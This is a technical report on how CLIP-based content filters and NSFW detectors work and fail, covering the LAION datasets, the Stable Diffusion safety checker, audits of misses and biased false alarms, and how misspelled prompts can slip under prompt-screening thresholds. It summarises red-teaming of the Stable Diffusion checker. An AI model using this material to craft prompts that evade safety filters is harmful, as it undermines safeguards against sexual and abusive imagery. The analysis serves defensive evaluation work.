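# CLIP-based content filters and NSFW detectors: how altered queries make them miss what they should catch

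## How a CLIP-based filter decides what to block

An image filter is software that decides which pictures a service will keep or show. A common kind is the "not safe for work" (NSFW) detector, which scores how likely a picture is to be sexual or otherwise unsuitable. Since 2021 many of these filters have used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how well a picture fits a sentence. OpenAI did not intend CLIP for filtering, but anyone can download it and it recognises a wide range of subjects without further training, which makes it an inexpensive base for a filter.

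A CLIP-based filter can fail by letting an unsafe item through, which is a miss or false negative, or by blocking a harmless one, which is a false alarm or false positive. This report is about misses caused by changing a character or two in a text query. Whether such a change can cause a miss depends on how the filter is built, especially whether it compares pictures with text and who typed that text.

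### Two encoders and one space

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which is called the input's embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same length, which is 512 numbers in ViT-B/32, a widely used small version, and 768 in the larger ViT-L/14. An embedding works like a position in a space of several hundred dimensions, where a picture and a sentence that describes it lie in similar directions from the origin.

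The usual measure of how well two embeddings match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For an image embedding u and a text embedding v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The top of the fraction is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The bottom is the product of their lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

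The training is what gives these angles a meaning. OpenAI collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet, searching for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 query terms and taking up to 20,000 pairs per term. The encoders then worked through this material in batches of 32,768 pairs. A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of a picture with a text, of which only N are real. Training adjusts both encoders so that the cosines of the N real pairs rise and those of the N² − N false ones fall. If sᵢⱼ = eᵗ · cos(uᵢ, vⱼ) is the scaled score of picture i with text j, the quantity that training makes as small as possible is

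L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ].

The first logarithm rewards picture i for scoring higher with its own text than with the other texts in the batch. The second rewards text i for scoring higher with its own picture than with the other pictures. The number t, also learned during training, controls how much small differences in the cosine matter.

The text encoder first converts the text to lower case and splits it into pieces from a fixed list of 49,152 entries. Capitalization therefore makes no difference, but a misspelled word usually splits into different pieces than the correct one, so the network starts from different input.

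### A sentence as a detector

Suppose an operator wants to keep pictures of bicycles off a website. Older filters required collecting thousands of pictures, labeling each one by hand, and training a classifier on them. With CLIP, the operator can type "a photo of a bicycle", compute the embedding of that phrase once, and take its cosine similarity with the embedding of each picture that arrives. The filter treats any picture with a high score as a picture of a bicycle.

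Radford and colleagues explain why this works by comparing it with a linear classifier, the simplest kind of trained detector, which multiplies a picture's features by fixed weights and adds up the results. Cosine similarity does the same when the vectors have length 1, with the text embedding as the weights. The text encoder therefore turns a phrase into a detector that someone would otherwise have had to train. When the team used category names as phrases and assigned each picture to the best match, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training pictures. The best earlier attempt of this kind had reached 11.5%.

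The drawback of this convenience is that the detector's behavior depends on how the phrase is worded. The word "crane" alone can mean a bird or a building machine, and ImageNet contains both. Putting a category name into the sentence "A photo of a …" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 such sentences added another 3.5. Misspelling the phrase also changes the detector's weights, but in a way nobody has chosen or tested.

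How this affects a filter depends on where the phrase comes from, which differs considerably among the designs that appeared in 2021 and 2022.

### Caption matching in LAION and DataComp

CLIP was first used as a filter on a large scale more for data quality than for safety. LAION, a non-profit group that publishes open datasets, wanted images with fitting captions for training new models. It took images and their alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Alt text is the description that a page's author attaches to an image for screen readers and for when the image does not load. Much of it is useless as a caption. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) note in *Who's in and who's out?* that many authors write alt text with search engines in mind, and that some of it consists of words like "blank".

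*LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes a pipeline that first drops texts shorter than five characters, images smaller than 5 kilobytes, and duplicates. It then computes the cosine similarity between the ViT-B/32 embeddings of each image and its alt text, and drops pairs that score below 0.3. The team chose this threshold after trying several values and having people judge how well the texts fitted the images. Values of 0.28 or 0.29 often seemed acceptable too, but 0.3 was the more cautious choice.

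A year later Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, used a cutoff of 0.28 for English pairs and 0.26 for all others, which they scored with a multilingual version of CLIP. This step removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left just under 6 billion. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, a benchmark for building datasets, kept the highest-scoring 30% of a pool of 12.8 billion pairs instead of using a fixed cutoff. With the largest training budget, a new CLIP model trained on that 30% reached 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.3% for one trained on the whole pool.

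Hong and colleagues report that the top 30% begins at a score of 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with ViT-L/14. A caption that people consider a good fit may score only about 0.3, so the score is not a percentage. A threshold is also specific to the model it was tuned on, so an operator who switches CLIP versions has to set it again.

If a web page has the misspelled caption "bicylce" under a photograph of a bicycle, the picture's embedding stays the same, but the caption's embedding usually moves away from it, and the cosine similarity between them falls. If it falls below the threshold, the filter drops the pair and wrongly excludes a good photograph. Caption matching does let unsafe material in, because an unsafe picture with an accurate caption scores as well as any other, but a misspelled caption makes such a picture more likely to be dropped.

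### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released to the public in August 2022, generates images from text prompts. The release included a safety checker but no description of how it worked. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out how the checker operates from the code of version 1.4.

1. The generator produces a picture from the user's prompt.
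2. CLIP's image encoder computes the embedding of that picture.
3. The checker compares the embedding with three stored vectors for "special care" concepts. If the picture lies close to any of them, the checker lowers the thresholds it will use in the next step.
4. The checker compares the embedding with 17 further stored vectors, each of which has its own threshold. If any of the 17 cosines exceeds its threshold, the checker blacks out the picture.

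The checker blocks a picture with embedding u if cos(u, cₖ) > tₖ − a for at least one k from 1 to 17, where cₖ is a stored concept vector and tₖ is its threshold. The adjustment a is zero for most pictures and positive for those close to a special care concept.

The stored vectors are embeddings of text. The checker ships with the embeddings of 17 phrases but not the phrases themselves. Rando and colleagues recovered the phrases by embedding a long list of candidate words and looking for vectors that matched the stored ones. They found 15 of the 17 exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concern sexual content, so the checker does not cover violence. The three special care concepts represent depictions of children.

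LAION had used the same principle about a year earlier to tag the pictures in its first dataset. It compared each picture's embedding with the embeddings of category words, some harmless ("selfie", "illustration", "landscape") and some sexual. It tagged a picture "NSFW" if the two best-matching words were both sexual, "UNSURE" if only one was, and "UNLIKELY" if neither was.

In both cases, the comparison uses text that the operator fixed in advance, not the user's prompt. A misspelled prompt may well lead the generator to produce a different image, but the checker evaluates only that image. Only a misspelling in the operator's own list could weaken the checker itself. It would distort the same concept for every picture, but a person who read the list would spot it. Outsiders could not read Stable Diffusion's list, which is a modest argument for publishing the phrases along with the vectors.

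### Detectors that take no text

The LAION NSFW detector (Schuhmann, 2022) is a small add-on to CLIP that uses a trained neural network instead of concept phrases. It takes the ViT-L/14 embedding of a picture, which is a list of 768 numbers, and outputs a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (NSFW). The network is a multi-layer perceptron, which multiplies its input numbers by learned weights, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this until one number remains. The operator picks a threshold and treats every picture that scores above it as unsafe.

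This calculation has no input for a caption, prompt or query. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), an audit of hateful content in LAION's datasets, likewise notes that the classifier it examined uses only images as input. A picture of a bicycle gets the same score whether its caption is right, misspelled or missing.

Text played a part only in gathering the detector's training examples. Schuhmann and colleagues searched LAION's earlier dataset for pictures whose embeddings lay near keywords from five categories: neutral pictures, drawings, and three sexual categories. With some additions from art collections, this gave more than 682,000 images. A misspelled keyword could have brought in poorer examples, but the builders typed the keywords, and users of the finished detector can't change them.

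LAION at first used the detector only to label images. Every pair in LAION-5B carries a score, about 3% of the images count as NSFW, and users of the dataset choose whether to exclude them. The DataComp team trained its own classifier on CLIP embeddings with LAION's training data, combined it with a filter for the language of captions, and discarded about 19% of the 16.8 billion pairs it had downloaded. According to *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), LAION later used its detector to remove 176 million images when it reissued LAION-5B in a cleaned version.

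LAION's 2022 detector is still available in current software. NVIDIA's NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing training data, includes an image filter, and the documentation page *NSFW Filter* lists LAION's detector as the source of the model. On first use, the software downloads the weights, about 20 megabytes, from LAION's repository. The filter accepts only precomputed ViT-L/14 image embeddings, and by default it removes every image that scores above 0.5. The documentation for release 26.04, which NVIDIA dates to April 2026, lists the same source. NVIDIA's *Release Notes for NeMo Curator 26.09* do not mention removing the filter, although this is only weak evidence that it remains.

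It is unclear how many projects run the detector, and there are alternatives. *MONET* (2026), a large collection of captioned images, used two other open-source detectors and one of its own, and removed an image if any of the three flagged it. But it kept only the LAION pairs that also appear in LAION's cleaned release, so some of the older detector's decisions have probably carried over.

Thresholds also vary between users. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, which includes a CLIP-based classifier of this type in its comparisons, counts an image as NSFW if it scores above 0.7, while NVIDIA's default is 0.5. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. NVIDIA advises users to check a sample of scores and calibrate the threshold for their own purpose, which is sensible for any filter described here.

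Nearest-neighbour detection also works from pictures alone, and it needs no trained classifier on top of CLIP. The operator stores a set of labelled example pictures. The system computes the cosine similarity between each new picture and every stored example, then gives the new picture the label of the closest one. The version in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models* uses 1,500 examples, of which 500 are neutral, 500 are pornographic, and 500 are suggestive. The suggestive pictures serve as a buffer class for doubtful cases. The operator can extend such a filter to ban something new, such as bicycles, just by storing some pictures of it under the label "blocked".

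The query in this design is an image, so an attacker would have to change its pixels to change the detector's decision. The 2025 paper tests how well the detector withstands such changes. Misspelling words in a typed query exploits a different weakness, but both attacks work by moving an embedding.

### Filters that start from a typed query

In the remaining systems, the filter's output depends on text that someone types at the time of use. The two main forms are image search and prompt screening.

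For image search, the operator computes the embeddings of a whole collection in advance and stores them in an index built for fast lookup. When someone types a query, the text encoder computes its embedding, and the system returns the pictures whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it. LAION did this for its 5-billion-image dataset. The embeddings took a week to compute on 32 graphics processors and fill 9 terabytes, and the index takes up 800 gigabytes. For the query "A dog rolling in the snow at sunset", the first result was a picture captioned "sun snow dog", which the system found by comparing the query with the image, not with the caption.

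This kind of search becomes a filter when someone uses it to find things to remove. A moderator types a description of the unwanted material, looks through, say, the first hundred results, and deletes any that match. Similarly, LAION lets people use its search tool to check whether the dataset links to pictures of them, and then ask for those links to be removed. In both cases, a picture the search fails to find stays where it is, and nobody learns that it was missed.

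Misspelling the query in such a search changes the query's embedding. The stored pictures keep their embeddings, but their cosines with the query change. This does harm when the cosines of the wanted pictures fall more than those of other pictures, and the wanted pictures drop past the point where the moderator stops looking. If all the cosines fell by the same amount, the results would stay in the same order and the moderator would notice nothing.

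In prompt screening, both sides of the comparison are text. A service that generates pictures keeps a list of blocked concepts, and before it runs the generator it compares the user's prompt with that list. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, describe the common form of the rule. With f for the text encoder, P for the set of blocked phrases and τ for a threshold, the service refuses a prompt p if

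cos(f(p), f(q)) > τ for at least one phrase q in P.

Prompt screening, like caption matching, decides by the absolute value of the score, but it lets a prompt through when the score is low, whereas caption matching discards a low-scoring pair. Zhang and colleagues consider filters of this type fragile because a small change of wording can bring the similarity just under τ while the meaning stays the same.

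Plain matching of this sort also has difficulty because a prompt's embedding reflects all of its words. In "a man repairs a bicycle in a bright kitchen", most of the words have nothing to do with bicycles, and they pull the embedding away from that of "bicycle" on its own. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) tries to solve this by adding a trained layer on top of the generator's text encoder, which remains unchanged. For each blocked concept, the layer gives more weight to the parts of the prompt that relate to the concept and less to the rest. It then computes one vector for the concept and one for the prompt, and the service refuses the prompt if the two are closer than a set distance.

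Liu and colleagues trained the layer on a blocked concept, a prompt that contains it, and a nearly identical prompt without it. The training covered 578 concepts, and an operator can later add or delete concepts without retraining. The aim was to catch prompts that express a blocked idea in other words, including prompts written to deceive the text encoder. Altered spellings still pass through that encoder first, so they may still affect the filter. The added layer may offset some of that effect, so a measurement on plain CLIP cannot be applied to Latent Guard without a separate test.

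### Whose text it is, and which way the error goes

The table sets the designs side by side. It assumes a filter that uses CLIP and nothing else.

| Design, and the text it reads | Who writes that text | Error that a misspelling causes |
|---|---|---|
| Caption matching: the caption of each picture | The author of the web page | The score falls and the filter drops the pair, even if it is harmless |
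| Stable Diffusion checker: fixed concept phrases, stored as vectors | The operator, in advance | None through a user's typing; a slip by the operator would affect every picture |
| LAION NSFW detector: no text | Nobody | None |
| Nearest-neighbour detection: no text | Nobody | None |
| Image search: the typed query | A moderator or another searcher | A miss: the wanted pictures rank too low to come up |
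| Prompt screening: the user's prompt | The user | A miss: the similarity stays under the threshold and the prompt goes through |

A changed query can cause a miss only in the last two rows, image search and prompt screening, where a person types text while the filter is in use. Findings about misspelled queries don't directly apply to the LAION detector, which has no query.

Real pipelines also contain filters that are not built on CLIP. For its first dataset, LAION checked the captions of pictures that CLIP had tagged as doubtful against a list of forbidden words. DataComp ran captions through Detoxify, a classifier for obscene or threatening language. A misspelled word can get past a word list in particular, but both projects checked the pictures as well. A buyer learns more by asking which component of a product reads text, and whose text it reads, than by asking whether the product "uses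 CLIP".

In image search, a moderator looking for unwanted pictures wants to find them, so the misspellings to expect are accidental, and a spelling checker in the search box or a second query would catch many of them. In prompt screening, the author of a prompt may want the filter to fail and can try variants until one gets through. The risk there depends more on the worst edit a patient person could find than on the average damage from a random typo.

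However, a misspelled prompt that gets past the filter is dangerous only if the generator still produces the unwanted picture. In Latent Guard's setting, the filter and the generator share one text encoder, so if a changed letter alters the encoding of "bicycle" so much that the filter no longer recognises it, the generator may not draw a bicycle either. If the generator does produce the unwanted picture, a checker that examines the finished image, as Stable Diffusion's does, may still block it.

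## 2021 to 2024: what the filters missed in ordinary use

Filters built on CLIP also miss unsafe pictures when nobody has altered a caption, a prompt or an image. From 2021 to 2024, outside researchers checked several of these systems on ordinary material, and their results are a baseline for judging how many more misses a misspelled query causes. Some misses came from weak detectors, but others happened because the filter had no concept for the subject or because nobody acted on the detector's high score.

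### Tags and captions in LAION-400M

LAION released its first dataset, LAION-400M, in 2021, along with a web page for searching it. Users soon noticed that harmless queries brought up pornographic and violent pictures. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, tried the page and got explicit results from ordinary words for relatives, nationalities and women.

A search page returns only the closest matches, so searching could not show the team how common NSFW pictures were in the dataset. LAION had put their share below 1%. The team therefore downloaded the metadata of all 413,871,335 image-text pairs and picked out those whose text contained "Desi" (a term for people and things from South Asia), "Nun" or "Latina". They checked whether the caption or web address also contained any of seven words that suggest pornography or obscenity, then looked up how CLIP had tagged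 the pairs that did.

| Word in the caption | Pairs | Pairs with a suspicious word | Of these, tagged "NSFW" | Tagged "UNSURE" | Tagged "UNLIKELY" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 | 164 | 2,291 | 9,327 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 | 273 | 863 | 1,623 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 | 918 | 5,724 | 4,013 |

About 5% of all 25,201 suspicious pairs carried the tag "NSFW", and 59% carried "UNLIKELY". LAION had described its tagging as cautious, accepting extra false alarms to reduce misses. Birhane and colleagues concluded that the tag was unreliable as a filter and that a filter should examine both the picture and its text.

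The 5% is not a detection rate, because the seven words included "hot" and "adult", which are common in harmless captions, and a plain string search for "hot" also finds "photo" and "hotel". The team also found many harmless pictures with obscene captions, which an image tag should let through. The gap between tags and captions is large enough to justify distrusting the tags, but someone would have had to look at a sample of the pictures to measure the miss rate.

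### Subjects that the Stable Diffusion checker left out

A filter that works from a list of concepts misses whatever the list omits. In 2022, Rando and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate violent and gory pictures, and its safety checker let them through because its concepts were all sexual. Changing the thresholds would not have helped. The researchers also found that some sexual pictures got past the checker, although it was meant to block them. They tested selected examples rather than a representative sample of prompts, so their work gives no overall miss rate.

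The checker also raised false alarms. It blacked out 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman" replaced his name. Pictures of Trump lie near one of the blocked concepts in CLIP's embedding space, which nobody could have guessed from the list of phrases. An operator who defines a detector by typing a phrase gets such associations along with the intended meaning, and has to test for them.

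The developers told Rando and colleagues that they knew the checker was far from perfect, and that they had hidden the phrases so users wouldn't see the explicit wording. The researchers thought the secrecy did more harm than good because application developers could not tell what the checker covered. They also argued that removing unsafe pictures from a generator's training data would probably prevent more harm than any filter on its output.

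### Did the illegal items in LAION-5B score high?

Much of Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues, who built it, left most unsafe material in the dataset so that researchers could study it, and warned that the published NSFW scores were not good enough to produce a "production-ready" subset. They did try to remove illegal material before release, again using CLIP embeddings.

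In December 2023, Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION's dataset still contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The study counted 3,226 suspected items, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). LAION (2023) took its datasets offline and said it had applied its own filters before releasing them.

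LAION's detector failed to recognize these items if it gave them low scores, but if it gave them high scores, it worked and people failed to use the result.

In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel told Hendrix (2023) that the detector had rated most of the items over 90% likely to be unsafe. After its own investigation, LAION (2024) reported that the overwhelming majority scored above 0.99.

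These figures could simply reflect how Thiel searched, since his first pass selected pictures with high scores. He took the entries that LAION's detector rated most unsafe and submitted their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such material, then checked the matches.

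In later steps, Thiel searched for pictures whose embeddings were close to those of confirmed items, instead of selecting by score. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one part of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 further candidates. PhotoDNA recognized 88 of the 1,954 that were still online. This step is not fully independent of the score, because LAION's detector tends to give similar scores to pictures with similar embeddings.

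Comparing exact fingerprints gives better evidence, because it uses neither scores nor embeddings. Thiel compared fingerprints in the dataset's metadata with those of known abuse images, and LAION did the same with much longer lists in 2024. LAION based its statement that most items scored above 0.99 on these matches as well as on Thiel's report, so the way Thiel began his search probably does not explain the high scores.

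LAION gives 0.95 as the lowest score among the matches, but it also recorded in its log of the investigation that 92 samples from Thiel scored lower. It did not record there how many samples he examined in total, but 92 would be only 9% even of the 1,008 confirmed items. Hong and colleagues also note that LAION's classifier failed to tag some of the illegal images.

The detector worked for most of the known items, so the failure was in how people used its score. LAION published the score but left high-scoring pictures in the dataset. Thiel said that the first Stable Diffusion models were trained on a broad selection that included such pictures. Stability AI told 404 Media that its own models were trained on a filtered subset, and that another company, RunwayML, had released version 1.5.

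LAION's separate filter for illegal material missed these items. According to Thiel, it compared pictures with a set of keywords, and some keywords named a legal category that CLIP was unlikely to have learned to associate with anything visible. A phrase works as a detector only if the captions in CLIP's training data used similar words for similar pictures.

None of this shows how the detector scores unidentified illegal images. About 30% of the links Thiel's team checked were dead, and the lists of known images are incomplete. Thiel called his count a significant undercount and guessed that the true number might be two to five times as high.

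### What LAION removed in 2024

LAION worked on its revision with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that gets abuse images taken offline. Both keep lists of hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and identical files have the same hash, so LAION could look for known images without opening them. It had already computed hashes for its whole dataset in early 2023 to guard against people swapping the images behind the links.

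The two organizations supplied 16.2 million hashes, 14 million of them from Canada. The Canadian list produced 1,129 matches and the British list 18. A list of 3,114 hashes from Thiel produced 1,714. Because the lists overlapped, the matches came to 2,236 separate links. LAION removed all of them, including the 1,008 that Thiel's study had confirmed.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and argues that claims of many thousands are therefore wrong. But the bound covers only exact copies of images on these lists. An image resized or recompressed before it was posted would no longer match the listed hash, and a new image would not be on any list, so Thiel's higher guess is still possible.

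LAION then used the detector's scores to remove far more than the known links, and released the dataset in two versions. For the "research" version, it dropped pairs that scored above 0.95 if a keyword filter also flagged the text. This removed 65 million pairs, or 1.1%. For the "research-safe" version, it dropped everything above 0.45, whatever the text said, removing a total of 176 million pairs, or 3%.

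The "research" version also checks captions for keywords, so a picture with a score of 0.97 stays in if its caption contains none of them, and a misspelled keyword may not count. The "research-safe" version avoids this problem by using only the picture's score.

LAION set the 0.95 threshold by looking at the scores of known illegal items, and the 0.45 threshold by inspecting samples from earlier versions of the dataset. LAION says the 0.45 threshold removes most NSFW pictures, so some will remain.

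### Explicit text in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues examined what NSFW filters had left in CommonPool, the DataComp team's pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They used a Cloudflare service to categorize the source websites of about 400,000 pairs. Of these, 4,104 (about 1%) came from sites that the researchers grouped as NSFW, a label that covered extremism and violence as well as pornography and nudity.

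A pair from such a site may be harmless, so the researchers read the texts and found 211 that were sexually explicit. Scaled up to the whole pool, the counts imply some 130 million pairs from NSFW sites, and between 6.3 and 7.2 million pairs whose explicit text had got past the filter. The range for explicit text looks too narrow, because the usual formula for a 95% interval gives about 5.8 to 7.7 million for 211 cases in 400,000.

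Hong and colleagues read only English text and did not look at the pictures. Their result is therefore strong evidence about DataComp's text filter, which does not use CLIP, but very weak evidence about its CLIP-based image filter. The true number of explicit pairs is probably higher than they reported, since they examined only sites that Cloudflare had categorized as NSFW.

DataComp's caption matching, with its 30% cutoff, kept 1,038 of the 4,104 pairs from NSFW sites (25%) and 11 of the 211 explicit texts. It removed most of the explicit text, although it wasn't designed to. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that several hundred thousand such texts would remain in the filtered dataset.

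### Why a miss usually costs more than a false alarm

Adjusting a detector's threshold to reduce misses increases false alarms. Suppose that the 176 million pairs LAION removed from LAION-5B were exactly the unsafe ones among the original 5.85 billion. A detector that missed 1% of unsafe pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones would let 1.76 million unsafe pairs through and discard about 57 million harmless ones.

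The same error rate produces 32 times as many false alarms as misses, because harmless pictures are 32 times as common. Raising the threshold to reduce the total number of errors is still usually a mistake for a training dataset, because a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Losing 57 million harmless pictures leaves more than 5.6 billion. A missed illegal picture exposes everyone who downloads the dataset to legal risk, spreads images of a victim further, and may influence the output of any model trained on it. False alarms are also easier to correct, since an operator can recheck the rejected pictures, whereas few people check the ones that passed.

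A standard rule from decision theory expresses this trade-off. Let p be the probability that a picture is unsafe, M the cost of a miss, and F the cost of a false alarm. Keeping the picture has an expected cost of p · M, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · F. Removing it is therefore the better choice when

p > F / (M + F).

If a miss is 32 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should remove every picture with more than a 1 in 33 chance (about 3%) of being unsafe. A threshold of 0.45 would suit someone who considers a miss only slightly worse than a false alarm, and 0.95 would suit someone who considers a false alarm 19 times worse than a miss. A detector's score may not be an accurate probability, so these figures don't establish whether LAION's choices were right. But they show that a default such as 0.5 reflects a judgement about how bad each error is, which the operator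 may not share.

Real detectors can have error rates well above 1%. Before LAION based its detector on CLIP, Schuhmann and colleagues tested an earlier one that used a different network. On 5,000 pictures they had checked by hand, it caught 96.45% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. At those rates, and under the same assumptions as before, the detector would let through 6.2 million unsafe pairs and discard about 450 million harmless ones.

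Several dataset builders have deliberately accepted more false alarms. *MONET* rejected a picture if any one of its three detectors flagged it, because different detectors miss different things. This removed 1.19 million pictures, on top of the 1.29 million that LAION's revision had already excluded, and left 118.6 million. *MONET* then inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of a few known NSFW pictures and found nothing more, but that check covers only pictures that resemble the chosen examples.

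*mOSCAR* (2024), a multilingual collection of web documents with their images, reports a manual check of 1,000 images that its filter had removed and 1,000 that it had kept. Of the removed images, 63.4% were NSFW, so more than a third were false alarms, probably due in part to a rule that discarded a whole document if one image in it looked unsafe. The check found no NSFW content among the kept images, but a sample of that size is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3 million unsafe images per billion.

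### Who bears the false alarms

The calculation above wrongly assumes that all false alarms are equally harmful and occur at random. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) measured false alarms for LAION's CLIP-based detector, Stable Diffusion's checker, and a third classifier that does not use CLIP. The study used 11,106 pictures of people from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a dataset collected from the web, and 11,628 from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with 11,685 pictures without people as a control.

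LAION's detector, with a threshold of 0.7, flagged only one of the control pictures. It flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of the pictures of men in GCC, and 5.1% and 0.8% in MSCOCO. Many of the women were playing sports, eating or posing for the camera. The researchers masked parts of the pictures to see what influenced the score, and found that faces, particularly women's, influenced it most.

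Stable Diffusion's checker had a smaller gap between women and men. On GCC, it flagged 5.5% of pictures of women and 4.1% of pictures of men, and on MSCOCO there was almost no difference. It also blocked pictures of sausages and doughnuts. Both CLIP-based filters flagged pictures of people with lighter skin more often than pictures of people with darker skin, but the samples contained about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. On GCC, LAION's detector also flagged 12.3% of pictures of people aged 15 to 29, compared with 3.5% of pictures of people aged 30 to 64.

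Leu and colleagues treated all these pictures as safe, but some of those from GCC may have been borderline, so 18.5% may be somewhat too high. Borderline pictures probably don't explain a gap of 18 percentage points, though. They did not measure misses because they lacked a suitable set of labelled unsafe pictures. Lowering the threshold can only add false alarms, so on the same pictures, LAION's threshold of 0.45 would remove at least as many pictures of women as 0.7 does.

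Caption matching also has uneven effects. Hong and colleagues examined about 11,000 CommonPool pictures in which face-recognition software found a single face. The software classed 42% more pictures as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more after. The filter removed a larger share of older women than of older men. It also removed a larger share of pairs from non-Western websites and of texts that contained words such as "lesbian" or "transgender".

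In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three NSFW classifiers on artistic nudes and found that errors depended on the gender of the person shown and the style of the work. An artist may lose income when a social platform rejects a picture, whereas a dataset builder loses only one picture among billions.

In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb (2026) compared similarity-based filters with newer vision-language models, which examine a picture and give a written reason for their decision. On pictures from the same GCC collection, two of these models were stricter with men and two removed more pictures of women. Buyers therefore can't assume which way a product is biased and have to measure it.

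These findings weaken the case for low thresholds where the unwanted material is only suggestive and a false alarm blocks someone's speech. They weaken it much less for illegal material, because a single miss can do serious harm. For illegal images that experts have already identified, an operator can avoid most of the trade-off between misses and false alarms by matching images against known hashes.

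### The case for hash lists

If the list is correct, an exact hash match almost never flags a harmless picture, whoever appears in it. Matching doesn't use captions or queries, so changes in spelling don't affect it. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while collecting the data if it had consulted a child safety organization. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* also recommends checking future datasets against lists of known material.

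Hash matching can't recognize new images, and exact hashes fail after any change to the file. Perceptual hashes, such as PhotoDNA's, tolerate small changes, and Thiel would prefer to see them applied to whole datasets. Coverage also varies greatly between lists, as the 1,129 Canadian and 18 British matches show. Hash lists therefore can't replace a detector, which might catch an unfamiliar image.

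After revising its dataset, LAION similarly concluded that even the best current filters were not reliable enough on their own to keep illegal images out of data collected from the web. It recommended that anyone building such a dataset obtain hash lists from expert organizations, which would let them remove known illegal images without looking at them. For the longer term, it proposed a shared initiative to make the lists available to researchers, with the relevant hashes mixed into a much larger number of irrelevant ones so that nobody could use the lists to find the images.

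## 2018 to 2024: how changed characters came to be studied as a weakness

LAION's tags and Stable Diffusion's safety checker missed unsafe pictures even when no one had altered any text. In image search and prompt screening, a typo that a person barely notices can cause further misses because it can greatly change the model's input. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers documented this problem mostly in translation, text classification and text search. Few of them worked with CLIP, but its text encoder takes in words in much the same way as many of the models they tested.

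### What a misspelling does to the input

Like CLIP's text encoder, most language models use a tokenizer, a program that splits text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list. Common words usually have their own token, and the tokenizer builds rarer words from several shorter ones. It replaces each token with its number in the list, and the model uses that number to look up a learned vector. The encoder's layers then combine these vectors so that each one reflects the words around it. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) describes the same steps for CLIP.

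The numbers contain no information about spelling. The number for "bicycle" doesn't indicate that the word begins with a "b", or that "bicylce" is nearly the same word. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) calls models that receive text only as these numbers "character-blind". Such a model can learn some spelling from captioned pictures that contain writing, but it has to learn each token's spelling separately.

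Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) give an example of how a typo changes a model's input in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*. The tokenizer of BERT, a widely used language model from Google, has a single token for "information" but splits "infromation" into four: "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion". Swapping two letters therefore gives the model four vectors instead of one, and none of them is the vector for "information". CLIP's tokenizer has a different list of pieces and may split the misspelling in other places.

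To see how typical this was, Zhuang and Zuccon put one random typo into each of 6,975 search queries and repeated the procedure ten times. The original queries averaged about seven tokens. Every typo changed at least one token, and around 77% changed two or three. Some changed only one because they produced another word, as when "apple" became "apply". Search results got worse as more tokens changed.

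CLIP probably handles common misspellings better than rare ones. Its training captions came from the web, where common misspellings appear next to the right pictures, so the text encoder would have had much more opportunity to learn what they refer to.

### Counting edits

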